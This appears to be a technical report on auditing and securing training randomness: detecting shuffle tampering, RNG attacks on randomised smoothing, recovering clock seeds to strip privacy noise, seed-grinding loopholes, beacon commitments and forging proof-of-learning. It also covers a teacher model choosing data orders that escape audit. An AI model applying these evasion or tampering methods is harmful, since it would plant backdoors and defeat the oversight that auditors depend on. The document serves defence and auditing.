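| Order of 1,563 batches | Correlation with position | Correlation with the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | 0 ± 0.025 | 0 ± 0.025 |
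| Low–high | +1 | about +1 |
| High–low | −1 | about +1 |
| Oscillating | about 0 | about −1 |
| Two hard, two easy, and so on | about 0 | about 0 |

The last order passes both tests, but batches two places apart have a correlation of about −1, so several distances are worth checking. With 20 correlations per epoch over 100 epochs, a threshold of four standard deviations would falsely flag about one honest run in eight.

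The losses in an ordinary training log don't suit this test because they fall as the network learns. Suppose the average loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.2 during the first epoch, and batch losses vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation between loss and position is then about −0.84, even if nobody tampered with the shuffle. An auditor who overlooked the trend would conclude that someone had put the hardest batches first.

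Scoring all the examples with one fixed model solves this. The checkpoint from just before the epoch is suitable because a fresh shuffle is independent of everything before it. Using the checkpoint from after the epoch would bias the scores, because the network gives lower losses to the examples it trained on most recently. If the declared procedure reuses the same shuffle every epoch, even the earlier checkpoint reflects that order, so the auditor needs a separately trained model.

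To detect reshuffling, the auditor can also examine the contents of each batch. If the attacker groups examples of similar difficulty into batches of 32, the batches' average losses vary up to 5.7 times as much as they would after an honest shuffle. To detect grouping by class, the auditor can use a chi-squared statistic that compares the number of images from each class with the 3.2 expected in a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images. The statistic averages 9 after an honest shuffle, but is 288 for a batch with only one class.

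These tests find only the patterns that the auditor thinks to look for. An attacker might sort by income or sex, or change just a few batches. Moving three batches from the middle of the epoch shifts the correlation between loss and position by only about 0.006, well within the range for honest runs. The auditor should test the beginning and end of each epoch separately, and include in the tests any group whose treatment matters.

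### Testing the generator's output

Statistical test suites, such as TestU01 by L'Ecuyer and Simard and SP 800-22 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), look for patterns in a generator's raw bits. The simplest of the 15 tests in SP 800-22, the frequency test, counts ones and zeros. A million fair bits contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. NIST expects a good generator to pass each test on at least 980 of 1,000 sequences.

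Prabhu and colleagues found no framework that ran its generators through such a suite, and they cite NIST's advice to treat a pass only as a first step. A pass is weak evidence of an honest run because a generator passes as easily with a seed chosen by the attacker as with an honest one. The tests also miss hostile code that rearranges the data after the shuffle, since it doesn't affect the generator's output.

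Even an altered generator can pass. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked the noise that randomised smoothing uses to certify a classifier's answers. If p is a lower confidence bound on the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer when the user adds Gaussian noise to the input, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

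where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With high confidence, no change to the input of length less than R alters the smoothed answer. For σ = 0.25, R is 0.32 at p = 0.90 and 0.58 at p = 0.99. An attacker who makes the noise less disruptive raises p, and the certificate then promises too much.

Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in NumPy. NumPy turns each 64-bit output into a normally distributed number. Eight bits determine the slice of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. Their skewness attack changes some negative signs to positive. A second attack halves the slice number in some draws, which moves the noise closer to zero.

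They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. For images whose predicted class stayed the same under attack, the table compares the certified radius under attack with the radius obtained with untampered noise. The last column gives the p-value of a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether 5,000 finished noise values follow a normal distribution.

| Change to the generator | Radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest increase | Frequency test passed, of 1,000 | Normality p-value |
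|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative sign | 28% of images | 81 times | 0 | 3 × 10^−44 |
| Every third negative sign | 14% | 27 times | 3 | 1 × 10^−15 |
| Every fifth negative sign | 9% | 18 times | 299 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Slice number in every fifth draw | 7% | 6 times | 309 | 0.045 |

The two results claimed in the abstract, a radius inflated by up to 81 times and an attack that NIST's tests fail to detect, come from different settings. Under the strongest attack, every million-bit sequence failed the frequency test. That attack also reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 314, which a user might notice. The largest increases in radius also overstate the typical harm. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius the method could certify was about 0.80, so an 81-fold increase is possible only if the radius with untampered randomness was below 0.01.

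The milder attacks are harder to detect but can still matter. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier measurements on ImageNet, a large image collection, in which the probability of finding an input that fools the classifier was 17% within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% within twice the radius. They report that the pass rates for the two mildest settings fell significantly only with sequences longer than 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the tests that caught these attacks.

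The general suite needs so much data because it counts each sign bit together with 63 bits that the tampering never changes. A million bits contain 15,625 outputs. Changing every fifth negative sign removes about 1,560 ones, or 3.1 standard deviations, so about 29% of sequences should still pass the frequency test, close to the 29.9% measured. With 100,000 bits, the shortfall is only one standard deviation. If the auditor counted only the sign bits within those 100,000 bits, the shortfall would be 7.9 standard deviations.

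Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the finished Gaussian noise as well as the raw bits. No single test reliably caught all their attacks. The mildest slice attack passed the Shapiro–Wilk test at NIST's threshold of 0.01. With 100,000 samples, all six normality tests caught every altered generator, but one also rejected the unaltered PCG64.

Test results can also mislead about security. Dahiya and colleagues call PCG64 cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues point out that none of NumPy's generators is. Dahiya and colleagues also report that the Mersenne Twister failed the frequency test on all 1,000 sequences. The format of the test file probably caused this, since the Mersenne Twister is known to produce ones and zeros in nearly equal numbers.

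Testing during training would check the numbers actually used, but it is slow. When Prabhu and colleagues tested samples of 100 values in PyTorch, one epoch took 132 seconds instead of 15. Their threshold of 0.01 would also flag about one untampered sample in a hundred. Their tests did catch an altered function that drew initial weights from the wrong distribution, but they would miss a rearrangement of correctly drawn weights because they ignore order.

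### Retraining with fresh seeds

The auditor can also repeat the training with new seeds that nobody chose and compare the models' behaviour. This doesn't need an order log, but it requires at least one more training run. The new run must use independent storage and software, or the same hostile code may tamper with it too.

Comparing the weights of runs with different seeds would not reveal tampering, because honest seeds also lead to different weights. Even with the original seed, hardware noise makes the weights diverge when the same updates are repeated (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023). Protocols for proving to outsiders how a model was trained therefore allow a tolerance when they compare weights.

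The more accuracy varies between honest runs, the more runs the auditor needs. If it varied as little as in Picard's experiment, a single honest rerun would reveal the 11-point loss that batch reordering caused on CIFAR-10. Shumailov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points for their own image tasks. At 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.2, so an 11-point loss is suspicious but not conclusive. For language tasks, they report a standard deviation of up to 15 points. With that much variation, one rerun could not confirm even the 34-point loss on AGNews.

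The auditor can use ranks to avoid assuming a normal distribution. If the original run was honest, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of 20 runs, so reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 reruns. Checking fairness between groups may take less computation. In the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, fairness depended mainly on the latest epoch, so an auditor could repeat only that epoch from a saved checkpoint. Twenty repetitions would take about 7% of the computation of a full 300-epoch run.

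Retraining can't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happens to test its trigger. It is also weak evidence where honestly chosen seeds produce very different behaviour. On McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, for example, a score anywhere from 0% to 66% would not be suspicious.

### Whether order effects escape an audit

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux argues that no content-level audit he knows of would detect the effects of data order, because each example is legitimate, the overall data distribution stays the same, and the gradients within each batch look normal. He is most concerned about a teacher model that orders the examples for a student model and is rewarded for the student's performance. Such a teacher could find influential orders without anyone intending it, and nobody would have a reason to investigate because the student would perform well.

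Hashing the dataset, reviewing the labels and counting how often each example is used would all miss a malicious permutation, but the auditor can also record and inspect the order. Replaying a declared shuffle catches any departure from it, even if the auditor doesn't know what the attacker was sorting by. Comparing the order in two epochs would expose the fixed orders in LeDoux's experiment. With 300,000 examples, the correlation between positions in two independent shuffles has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.002, while a repeated order gives exactly 1.

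LeDoux also acknowledges that several measurements, including the correlation between successive batch gradients, distinguished his consistent orders from shuffled ones. Nobody has yet turned these measurements into a monitoring tool with a known false-alarm rate.

His concern remains serious when the declared procedure isn't a random shuffle. If a teacher model is supposed to choose the order, the auditor has no seed from which to replay it and no reason to expect it to be independent of loss or class. A complete log would record the order the teacher chose, but the auditor would still have to work out how it affected the student.

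The table applies to runs with a declared random shuffle and a log of what actually reached the network. Checking the other random draws by replay also requires their seeds and a record of the values used.

| Attacker's power | Replay | Usage counts | Loss and class tests | Generator tests | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the seed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Choose the seed | No | No | Only if the order is extreme | No | Only if the result is unusual |
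| Choose the permutation | Yes | No | If the order follows a tested feature | No | If the harm is large and measured |
| Replace batches | Yes | Yes | If the batches follow a tested feature | No | If the harm is large and measured |
| Set initial weights or dropout masks | Yes | No | No | If the distribution changes | If the harm is large and measured |
| Alter added noise | Yes | No | No | If the distribution changes and the sample is large | If the harm is large and measured |
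| Control the train/test split | Yes | No | If one part is easier than the other | No | Yes, with a fresh split |

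## Generating training randomness securely

An audit can only find tampering after the run. An honest trainer who doesn't trust everyone who supplies data or software can prevent some attacks by using a CSPRNG with a seed that nobody else knows. Outsiders who distrust the trainer need further proof, because a dishonest trainer could still try many seeds in private.

### What a CSPRNG guarantees

Let G be a generator that expands a seed s of b random bits into a long string G(s), and let r be a truly random string of the same length. A test D is any algorithm that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

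adv(D) = | P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(r) = 1) |

The generator is cryptographically secure if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. In theory, "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of b, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of b. In practice, b is fixed, often at 256, and cryptographers estimate how much advantage a test could gain with a given amount of computation. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure in this sense. Cryptographers trust AES and ChaCha20, two ciphers that can also serve as generators, because years of attacks have failed.

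One test that works against every generator is to try all the seeds and output 1 if any of them reproduces the string. With 32-bit seeds this takes 2^32 attempts and has an advantage of almost 1, so no generator with a 32-bit seed is secure, however good its algorithm. With a 256-bit seed, someone who could try 2^90 seeds would have an advantage of only 2^−166.

### Why this is enough for an honest trainer

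Suppose training on a fixed dataset S fails with probability at most δ when the random numbers are truly random, and an efficient test T can recognise failure. Then training with a CSPRNG fails with probability at most δ plus a negligible amount. To prove it, we build a test D out of the training run itself:

1. D receives a string x, which is either truly random or the output of G.
2. D trains a model on S, taking every random choice from x.
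3. D applies T to the model and outputs 1 if it has failed.

If x is truly random, D outputs 1 with probability at most δ. If x comes from G, D outputs 1 exactly as often as training with G fails. The two probabilities differ by adv(D), so

P(failure with G) ≤ δ + adv(D)

If the CSPRNG raised the failure rate from δ to δ + 0.01, the training run could be used to break the generator by distinguishing its output from true randomness. D takes as long as one training run plus the test, so the generator has to withstand at least that much computation. A run of 10^26 operations is about 2^86, far too few to search 256-bit seeds.

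Nobody can compute a model's true error exactly, but D can estimate it from fresh examples, which are needed only for the proof and don't have to be collected in practice. Suppose that under true randomness the error exceeds 10% with probability at most δ, and that D measures the error on 100,000 fresh examples and outputs 1 if it is above 11%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measurement is off by more than one percentage point in a given direction with probability at most e^−20. With the CSPRNG, the error therefore exceeds 12% with probability at most δ + 2e^−20 + adv(D), where 2e^−20 is about 4 in a billion.

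Guarantees about averages, such as the stability bounds, also carry over to training with the CSPRNG. For a loss between 0 and 1, D can output 1 with probability equal to the loss. Switching to the CSPRNG therefore changes the average loss by at most adv(D) and the expected gap by at most twice that.

The result is consistent with the earlier count of possible orders. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^708,356 orders of 50,000 images, so almost every order remains impossible. But any measurable failure caused by the missing orders would distinguish G from true randomness.

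### The conditions

The proof requires the data to be fixed before the trainer draws the seed. D is given S at the start, so it cannot reproduce a dataset that somebody chose by looking at the seed. The seed must also be too long to guess and kept secret from anyone who can still influence the run.

Finally, nobody may choose the seed. The definition assumes that all seeds are equally likely, and an attacker who picks a bad one can make failure certain. The same caution applies to constants inside the generator. According to the encyclopedia entry *NIST SP 800-90A*, an early version of that standard included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that probably contained a backdoor inserted by the National Security Agency.

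### Suppliers who can see or predict the draws

Many datasets grow while software is sampling from them, so a data supplier may be able to react to the draws. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) studied this as a game in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the decision before submitting the next item. The adversary wins if the final sample is not representative of all the items submitted.

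The adversary can win by always submitting the midpoint of a range that starts as 0 to 1. It moves to the upper half of the range if the sampler keeps the number and to the lower half if it doesn't. For example, if the sampler keeps 0.5, discards 0.75 and 0.625, and keeps 0.5625, the two kept numbers are the two smallest. The kept numbers are always the smallest submitted so far, however long the game lasts, so the median of the sample can be far from the median of the whole stream even though the sampler makes every decision at random.

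The attack needs very precise numbers, because the range halves each time. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that a large enough sample defeats any adversary when the number of properties at stake is limited. They considered reservoir sampling, which keeps the first k items and then keeps the i-th item with probability k/i, replacing a random earlier one. Let R be a collection of properties, such as "brighter than 0.3". With probability at least 1 − p, the share of items with each property in R differs between the sample and the stream by at most a, provided that

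k ≥ 2 · (ln|R| + ln(2/p)) / a²

For data fixed in advance, the VC dimension of R replaces ln|R|, up to constants. The VC dimension can be much smaller than ln|R|. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev used an example with VC dimension 1 to show that, in general, some increase over the VC dimension is unavoidable when the data are not fixed in advance.

The next table applies these results to a test set of 10,000 items, sampled from 60,000, at 95% confidence.

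| What the supplier knows | Property | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the draws | One, fixed in advance | 1.4 |
| All past draws | One, fixed in advance | 2.7 |
| All past draws | Any threshold on a 64-bit number | 9.8 |
| All future draws | One, fixed in advance | 83 |

In the last row, the supplier sends an easy image whenever the sampler will keep it for the test set, and a hard one otherwise. Every image in the test set is then easy, compared with a sixth of those in the whole collection. A larger sample doesn't restore the guarantee. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's theorem doesn't cover this case, since its adversary can see only past draws.

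They point out that if a deterministic method works on every fixed stream, it is automatically safe from adaptive adversaries. A sampler with a known seed is also deterministic, but it fails on some streams, and the supplier can calculate which ones.

The theorem assumes true randomness and allows the adversary unlimited computing power. With a CSPRNG, it still holds against efficient adversaries, with at most a negligible increase in the probability of failure. Otherwise, a distinguisher D could tell the CSPRNG from true randomness by running the supplier and the sampler together and checking whether the sample misrepresents the stream. An ordinary generator gives no such protection. If the sampler uses a generator with a 32-bit seed and keeps each item with probability 1/6, about 60 decisions should be enough for the supplier to identify the seed and predict every later draw.

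Even perfect randomness doesn't prevent every attack of this kind. A supplier who sees an image enter the test set can send copies of it, most of which will go into the training set. The measured error then falls because the network has memorised the test images. Freezing and deduplicating the dataset before drawing the split prevents this.

### A procedure

The following steps meet the conditions for a run on one dataset.

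1. Freeze the data and record a hash of them.
2. Draw a 256-bit seed from the operating system. In Python, *secrets.token_bytes(32)* does this.
3. Derive a separate key for each use by applying HMAC-SHA256, a hash function with a secret key, to a label such as "split", "weights", "dropout" or "order, epoch 17". The seed serves as the secret key.
4. Expand the key for the epoch with a CSPRNG, such as ChaCha20, and use the output to shuffle the examples.
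5. Repeat step 4 with a new key for every epoch.
6. Log the data hash, the seed, the software versions, each order and a hash of every example that reaches the network. Keep the seed private at least until the run ends.

For step 4, the Fisher–Yates shuffle goes through the positions i = n, n − 1, …, 2. At each position, it draws j uniformly from 1 to i and swaps items i and j. There are n × (n − 1) × … × 2 = n! possible sequences of draws. Each produces a different order, so all orders are equally likely if the draws are uniform.

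Separate keys stop random calls in one part of the program from changing the random numbers used in another, so an extra call in the augmentation code can't change the shuffle. They also let a trainer who resumes after a crash compute the order for epoch 17 without recomputing the first 16. The keys look unrelated to anyone without the seed, so the trainer can give an auditor the keys for the data order while keeping the key for any privacy noise secret.

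Common tools often give several generators the same seed. A convenience function in TensorFlow, Google's training framework, passes the same integer to Python, NumPy, TensorFlow and, where in use, PyTorch. NumPy's older interface and PyTorch on the CPU both run the Mersenne Twister and initialise it in the same way. With seed 0, the first raw output of both is 2,357,136,044. NumPy combines it with the next output to get 0.549, and PyTorch keeps its last 24 bits to get 0.496, so the two streams look independent but aren't. The *seed* function in delu, a small library, avoids this problem by computing a different seed for each generator from one base seed.

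A 256-bit key doesn't fit into the usual seeding functions. NumPy's older interface accepts only 32 bits, according to a comment in the code of Ray, a data-processing library. PyTorch's CPU generator also keeps at most 32 bits. The trainer should therefore compute the permutation outside the framework and pass the finished list to the data loader.

A fresh order every epoch prevents the effects of one unlucky order from building up, as they did in the two-batch example.

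### The bias of a remainder

Programs often turn a large random number u into a number below i by taking the remainder of u divided by i, which Prabhu and colleagues describe as the way to get a random integer in a range. The result is slightly biased unless i evenly divides the number of possible values of u. The table shows the bias for i = 3 when u is a three-bit number, which has eight possible values.

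| Remainder | Values of u | Probability | After rejecting 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 2/8 | 1/3 |

Rejection sampling removes the bias by discarding 6 and 7 and drawing again. Here it takes 1.33 draws on average.

With 32-bit numbers and 50,000 images, some positions are more likely than others by only one part in 86,000, but these deviations can add up over the 49,999 draws of a shuffle. Each draw from i positions deviates from uniform by at most i/(4 · 2^32) in total probability. Over the whole shuffle, the probability of any event can therefore rise by up to about 0.07, which the trainer would have to add to δ. With 64-bit numbers, the maximum rise is about 2 in 100 billion.

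For a very large dataset, the bias is large even for a single draw. With three billion documents and 32-bit numbers, each of the first 1.29 billion positions is twice as likely to be drawn as each of the rest. Rejection sampling removes this bias and takes only a few lines of code.

### What the frameworks do by default

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the generators and default seeds of the main frameworks and of several libraries for privacy and federated learning.

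| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on processors, Philox on GPUs | Operating system; system time on some Windows versions |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None, so the user must supply one |
| Keras for TensorFlow | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to 10^9 |
| Keras, standalone | The framework's | The constant "global_seed" |
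| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |
| Opacus, privacy for PyTorch | PyTorch's | PyTorch's |
| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow's | System time, for privacy noise added centrally |

None of these default generators is cryptographically secure. Some of the seeds are also short, so a good seed source helps less than the last column suggests. Keras, for example, has a range of a billion seeds, which is just under 30 bits.

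The entry for standalone Keras seems to be wrong. Keras' official documentation page *SeedGenerator class* lists the default seed as "None", which makes the software use an internal global generator. In *Negative seed values are being generated*, a user, daehyun99, traced this path in a debugger to a function that creates a random seed. Prabhu and colleagues may have mistaken the name of an internal setting for its value.

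According to TensorFlow's *set seed*, a documentation page for an earlier version, the software picks a random seed if the user sets none. If the user sets a seed for one operation but no global seed, TensorFlow combines it with a constant default global seed. Users may not expect this, and anyone who reads the code can predict the result.

Prabhu and colleagues found only one GPU-based CSPRNG that supports PyTorch, a library called torchcsprng that runs AES in counter mode. Its developers have not updated it since 2021, and it needs modification to work with current versions of PyTorch and Opacus. Opacus's developers recommend using its insecure default generator during development and torchcsprng for the final run, so users who follow this advice have to build the old library from source.

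### A seed taken from the clock

TensorFlow Federated, the system from the first section, seeds its privacy noise from the server's start time. A participant who knows that time to within ten seconds has only ten million candidate seeds to try, or about 23 bits. The server increases the seed predictably each round.

To test a candidate seed, the participant generates the noise it would have produced and subtracts that noise from the update the server sent out. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in each weight and the true updates have standard deviation 0.1. The right seed leaves values of about 0.1, while a wrong seed adds a second layer of noise and leaves values of about 1.4. Checking 100 weights is enough to identify the right seed, even among ten million candidates. At ten microseconds per candidate, the search takes 100 seconds on one processor core, and finding the seed reveals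 the noise in every round.

If the participant knows only the day the server started, there are 86 billion candidates, or 36 bits, and the search takes ten days. Splitting the search among many cores would shorten it to hours.

A clock seed is less dangerous when it is used to shuffle fixed data. A supplier who wants to exploit the order has to prepare the data before the run starts, when ten million orders are still possible. The seed becomes more dangerous if the supplier can keep sending data during the run, since the first few batches may reveal it.

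### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to enforce safer randomness without rewriting the frameworks. It first analyses the source code to find every function that depends on a core random function, such as the one that produces permutations. When the user's program starts, it replaces the core functions in memory. The user only has to import RNGGuard before anything else.

In static mode, RNGGuard creates a generator seeded by the operating system whenever a function call doesn't supply one, and switches to a CSPRNG for differentially private training. In dynamic mode, it also runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training, which is the slow check described in the previous section.

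Prabhu and colleagues timed one epoch of a small image network on CIFAR-10. The optimised dynamic mode tests only every tenth sequence of random numbers and lets training continue in the meantime.

| Training | Without RNGGuard | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 s | 22 s | 132 s | – |
| Differentially private | 55 s | about 64 s | 571 s | 108 s |

They report 46–112% overhead for single function calls in static mode, but their own timings for random integers imply only 28%. To check that the tool does no harm, they trained for 25 epochs with and without it and got accuracies of 21.37% and 21.09%. This shows that training still ran, but two runs at such low accuracy can't rule out a small effect.

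Static mode prevents accidents such as seeding from the clock. It protects less well against an attacker, for three reasons. For ordinary training, it keeps PyTorch's own generators, which have short seeds. Under the rule described, it may leave the default shuffle unchanged, because PyTorch's sampler passes its own generator to the permutation function. Finally, an auditor can't replay the run if the tool draws new seeds from the operating system without recording them, and Prabhu and colleagues don't mention recording them.

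DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, reported roughly the same number of violations when run on Opacus with and without a CSPRNG, so it could not detect the insecure generator. Trainers therefore have to check the code to find out which generator it uses.

### How much security ordinary training needs

Prabhu and colleagues require a CSPRNG only for differential privacy. For splitting, shuffling and initial weights, they ask for the right distribution and a safe seed, because they consider cryptographic generators too slow for general use. Shumailov and colleagues go further, concluding that developers must be able to "show the provenance of randomness" used to select batches. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) similarly treats their attacks as evidence that the assumptions behind guarantees for SGD matter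 in practice.

If the dataset is frozen and there is no adversary, it is probably enough for the random numbers to have the right distribution. Researchers have trained networks with the Mersenne Twister for years, and none of the experiments discussed here found that it harmed an honest run. When there may be an adversary, somebody also has to know where the seed came from. A distribution describes a procedure over many seeds, but each run uses only one, and a seed that an attacker picked can pass every test of distribution.

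The objection about speed doesn't apply to the split or the data order. Shuffling 50,000 images takes about 400 kilobytes of random numbers, which a modern processor can generate with AES in less than a millisecond, a negligible part of a 15-second epoch. Speed does matter for dropout masks and noise, which can require billions of random numbers. A reasonable compromise is to use a CSPRNG for the split, the order and any privacy noise, and to seed the framework's fast generator from a derived key for the dropout masks. The reduction then no longer covers dropout, but an auditor can still regenerate the masks from the log.

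Trainers who need a recognised standard can use the SP 800-90 series, which NIST also intends for non-cryptographic uses. SP 800-90A specifies generators based on hash functions and block ciphers, and SP 800-90B covers the physical sources of unpredictability. SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), completed the series in September 2025. It explains how to combine these generators and sources, and defines four classes of construction. One of them, RBGC, allows chains of generators on one computer, which is roughly what happens when a training program expands a seed from the operating system. The Mersenne Twister, Philox, ThreeFry and PCG64 are not among the approved generators. NIST is planning a second revision of SP 800-90A and took comments on the current version until November 2025, so trainers should record which version their generator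 follows.

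## Proving to an outsider that the randomness was honest

Even with a CSPRNG, a trainer can try many seeds and release only the model they prefer. To rule this out, the trainer has to fix everything else before getting the seed, and the seed has to depend on something the trainer can't control.

### Commit first, draw later

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues fresh random values at fixed times. Several organisations jointly run one called drand, and nobody can predict or choose its values unless enough of the operators collude. A trainer can use a beacon as follows.

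1. List the hash of every training example in a fixed order, the code, the software versions, the hyperparameters, the number of updates and the rule for resuming after a crash. Add a secret 256-bit random number r.
2. Publish a commitment c, which is the hash of all this, somewhere that records the time. Name a future beacon round.
3. When that round arrives with value b, compute the seed as H(b, c, r), where H is a cryptographic hash function.
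4. Derive every random draw from the seed, with a separate key for each use.
5. Save checkpoints during training and hash each one, together with the batches since the last. Combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, so that one 32-byte root fixes the whole record. Publish the root.
6. Use a beacon value issued after the root to choose which segments of the run to audit. A segment is the stretch between two checkpoints.
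7. Give the verifier r and the records. The verifier recomputes the seed and every data order, replays the chosen segments, and compares the hashes.

The trainer fixed c and r before b existed, so no choice of data, code or r could steer the seed. Because r is secret, nobody else can compute the seed, which matters if a privacy guarantee depends on keeping the batches secret. The protocol fails if the trainer can backdate c, because they can then wait for b and adjust the data until the seed suits them.

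*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of outsourced fine-tuning that uses drand for step 6 but not for the training seed. The parties agree in advance to use the first round after the provider seals the record, because a provider who could choose among several rounds could choose which steps the auditor checks.

Instead of using a beacon, the trainer and a verifier can generate the seed with a coin-toss protocol. The trainer sends the hash of a secret random number r, the verifier replies with a random number v, the trainer reveals r, and both compute the seed from r and v. The hash stops the trainer from changing r after seeing v, and the verifier has to choose v without knowing r. Outsiders can rely on the result only if they trust the verifier not to collude with the trainer, whereas anyone can check a beacon value.

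### How a trainer can still get several tries

If an honest seed produces some outcome with probability q, a trainer with k independent tries can get it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 1%, that is 2% with two tries, 10% with ten, 63% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. Each of the following loopholes gives a trainer extra tries.

A trainer can compute the seed from the training data instead of using a beacon. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud hash every example, join the hashes to a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, and hash the result to get the seed. They include the number so that the trainer can run several experiments, but it also lets a dishonest trainer try up to 4.3 billion seeds and choose the one they prefer.

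Removing the number would not help much, because the trainer could still change the seed by making harmless edits to the data. Adding or omitting a space at the end of each of 40 documents gives 2^40 (about a trillion) nearly identical datasets, each with its own seed. The credit-scoring company that wants to start with ten rich men and ten poor women would need about six million tries on average, which would take about a minute at ten microseconds each. With a beacon, the trainer has to make any edits before knowing their effect.

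In the coin toss, the trainer learns the seed first, as soon as v arrives. A trainer who dislikes the seed can withhold r, claim a network fault and ask to start again, and each restart gives them another try. If v alone becomes the seed whenever the trainer fails to reveal r, the trainer can still choose between two seeds. Counting every failure to reveal r as a failed audit prevents this, but it also fails an honest trainer whose connection really broke.

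If the seed comes from a public randomness beacon, a trainer can't bias it by acting last, but can still abandon a run and register a new commitment. If a public register lists every attempt, outsiders can correct for the number of attempts. With 50 registered attempts, the 95% margin of error on a test set of 10,000 images grows from 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Outsiders can't correct for attempts that a trainer makes under other names.

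Restarts within a run cause the same problem if the software draws new random numbers after each crash, because the trainer can fake crashes until the rest of the run goes well. A restart that has to reproduce the same draws gives the trainer no new choice. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show how to check this in *OPEN-1B*. Engineering problems split the training of their language model into seven parts. After each interruption, they went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some of the steps, and checked that the hashes matched those from before the interruption.

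### The chance of missing a short attack

Suppose a run has N segments, k of them are bad, and the verifier replays s segments chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one bad segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

If one of 100 segments is bad, an audit that replays s segments chosen at random has an s/100 chance of catching it. Replaying ten segments misses it nine times out of ten, and a 95% chance of catching it requires replaying 95.

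| Segments replayed, of 100 | 1 bad segment | 5 bad segments | 10 bad segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The first column matters most for backdoors, because most of the networks that Shumailov and colleagues attacked learned the trigger within three to five batches, which fit easily into one segment. Replaying later segments doesn't reveal the attack, since each follows correctly from the altered weights it started with. But repeated attacks are more likely to be caught. With a 10% audit of each model, a provider who plants one bad segment in each of 20 models escapes every audit with probability 0.9^20, or 12%.

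Replaying every shuffle takes little compute, so the verifier needs sampling only to check the training itself. An attacker therefore has to log the correct order and secretly train on something else, which the verifier can detect only by replaying the affected segment of training.

Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching a bad step by checking suspicious steps more often. In their scheme, the provider reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are and takes most of the sample from the top 15%. They tested this on runs of 100 steps with known attacks, choosing a sample size that gave at least a 90% chance of including a bad step.

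| Attack | Random samples needed | Guided samples needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four, 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate multiplied by four, 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Weight update skipped, 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The method slowed the audit for skipped updates because none of them reached the top 15%. An auditor also wouldn't know in advance how many steps were bad, so they couldn't set the sample size this way. Xia and colleagues list manipulated randomness among seven threats but don't simulate it, so it is unclear whether a malicious order would stand out. Random sampling is safer against it because an attacker who knows the ranking rule can try to keep the reported figures ordinary.

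### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues gave the first formal definition of such a training record in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The record contains checkpoints, the positions of the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and the hyperparameters. They wanted the record to let a model's owner show that they had done the work of training it, and wanted forging a record to take at least as much work as honest training.

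The verifier repeats selected steps and checks that the results match the record, within a tolerance for hardware noise. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a record is valid if

d(θ_{k+1}, g(θ_k, x_k)) ≤ ε

for every step k, where x_k is the recorded batch, g is the training update, d is a distance between sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

Trainers only declare the order of their data. One who sorts the examples maliciously and records that order will pass verification, because training on the recorded batches produces the recorded weights.

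The proofs can also be forged with much less computation than honest training takes. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues made valid proofs by starting from a finished model and altering data points so that training on them appeared to produce that model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes further weaknesses. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), fixing them depends on a better understanding of optimisation, and designing a version of proof-of-learning that withstands such attacks is still an open problem.

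### Tying the order to the data

The data-dependent seed of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defends against these forgeries. To design an example that moves the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know what the weights will be when training reaches that example. Under this scheme, changing a single bit of one example changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of all the examples. The forger's example then ends up at a different position in a different run.

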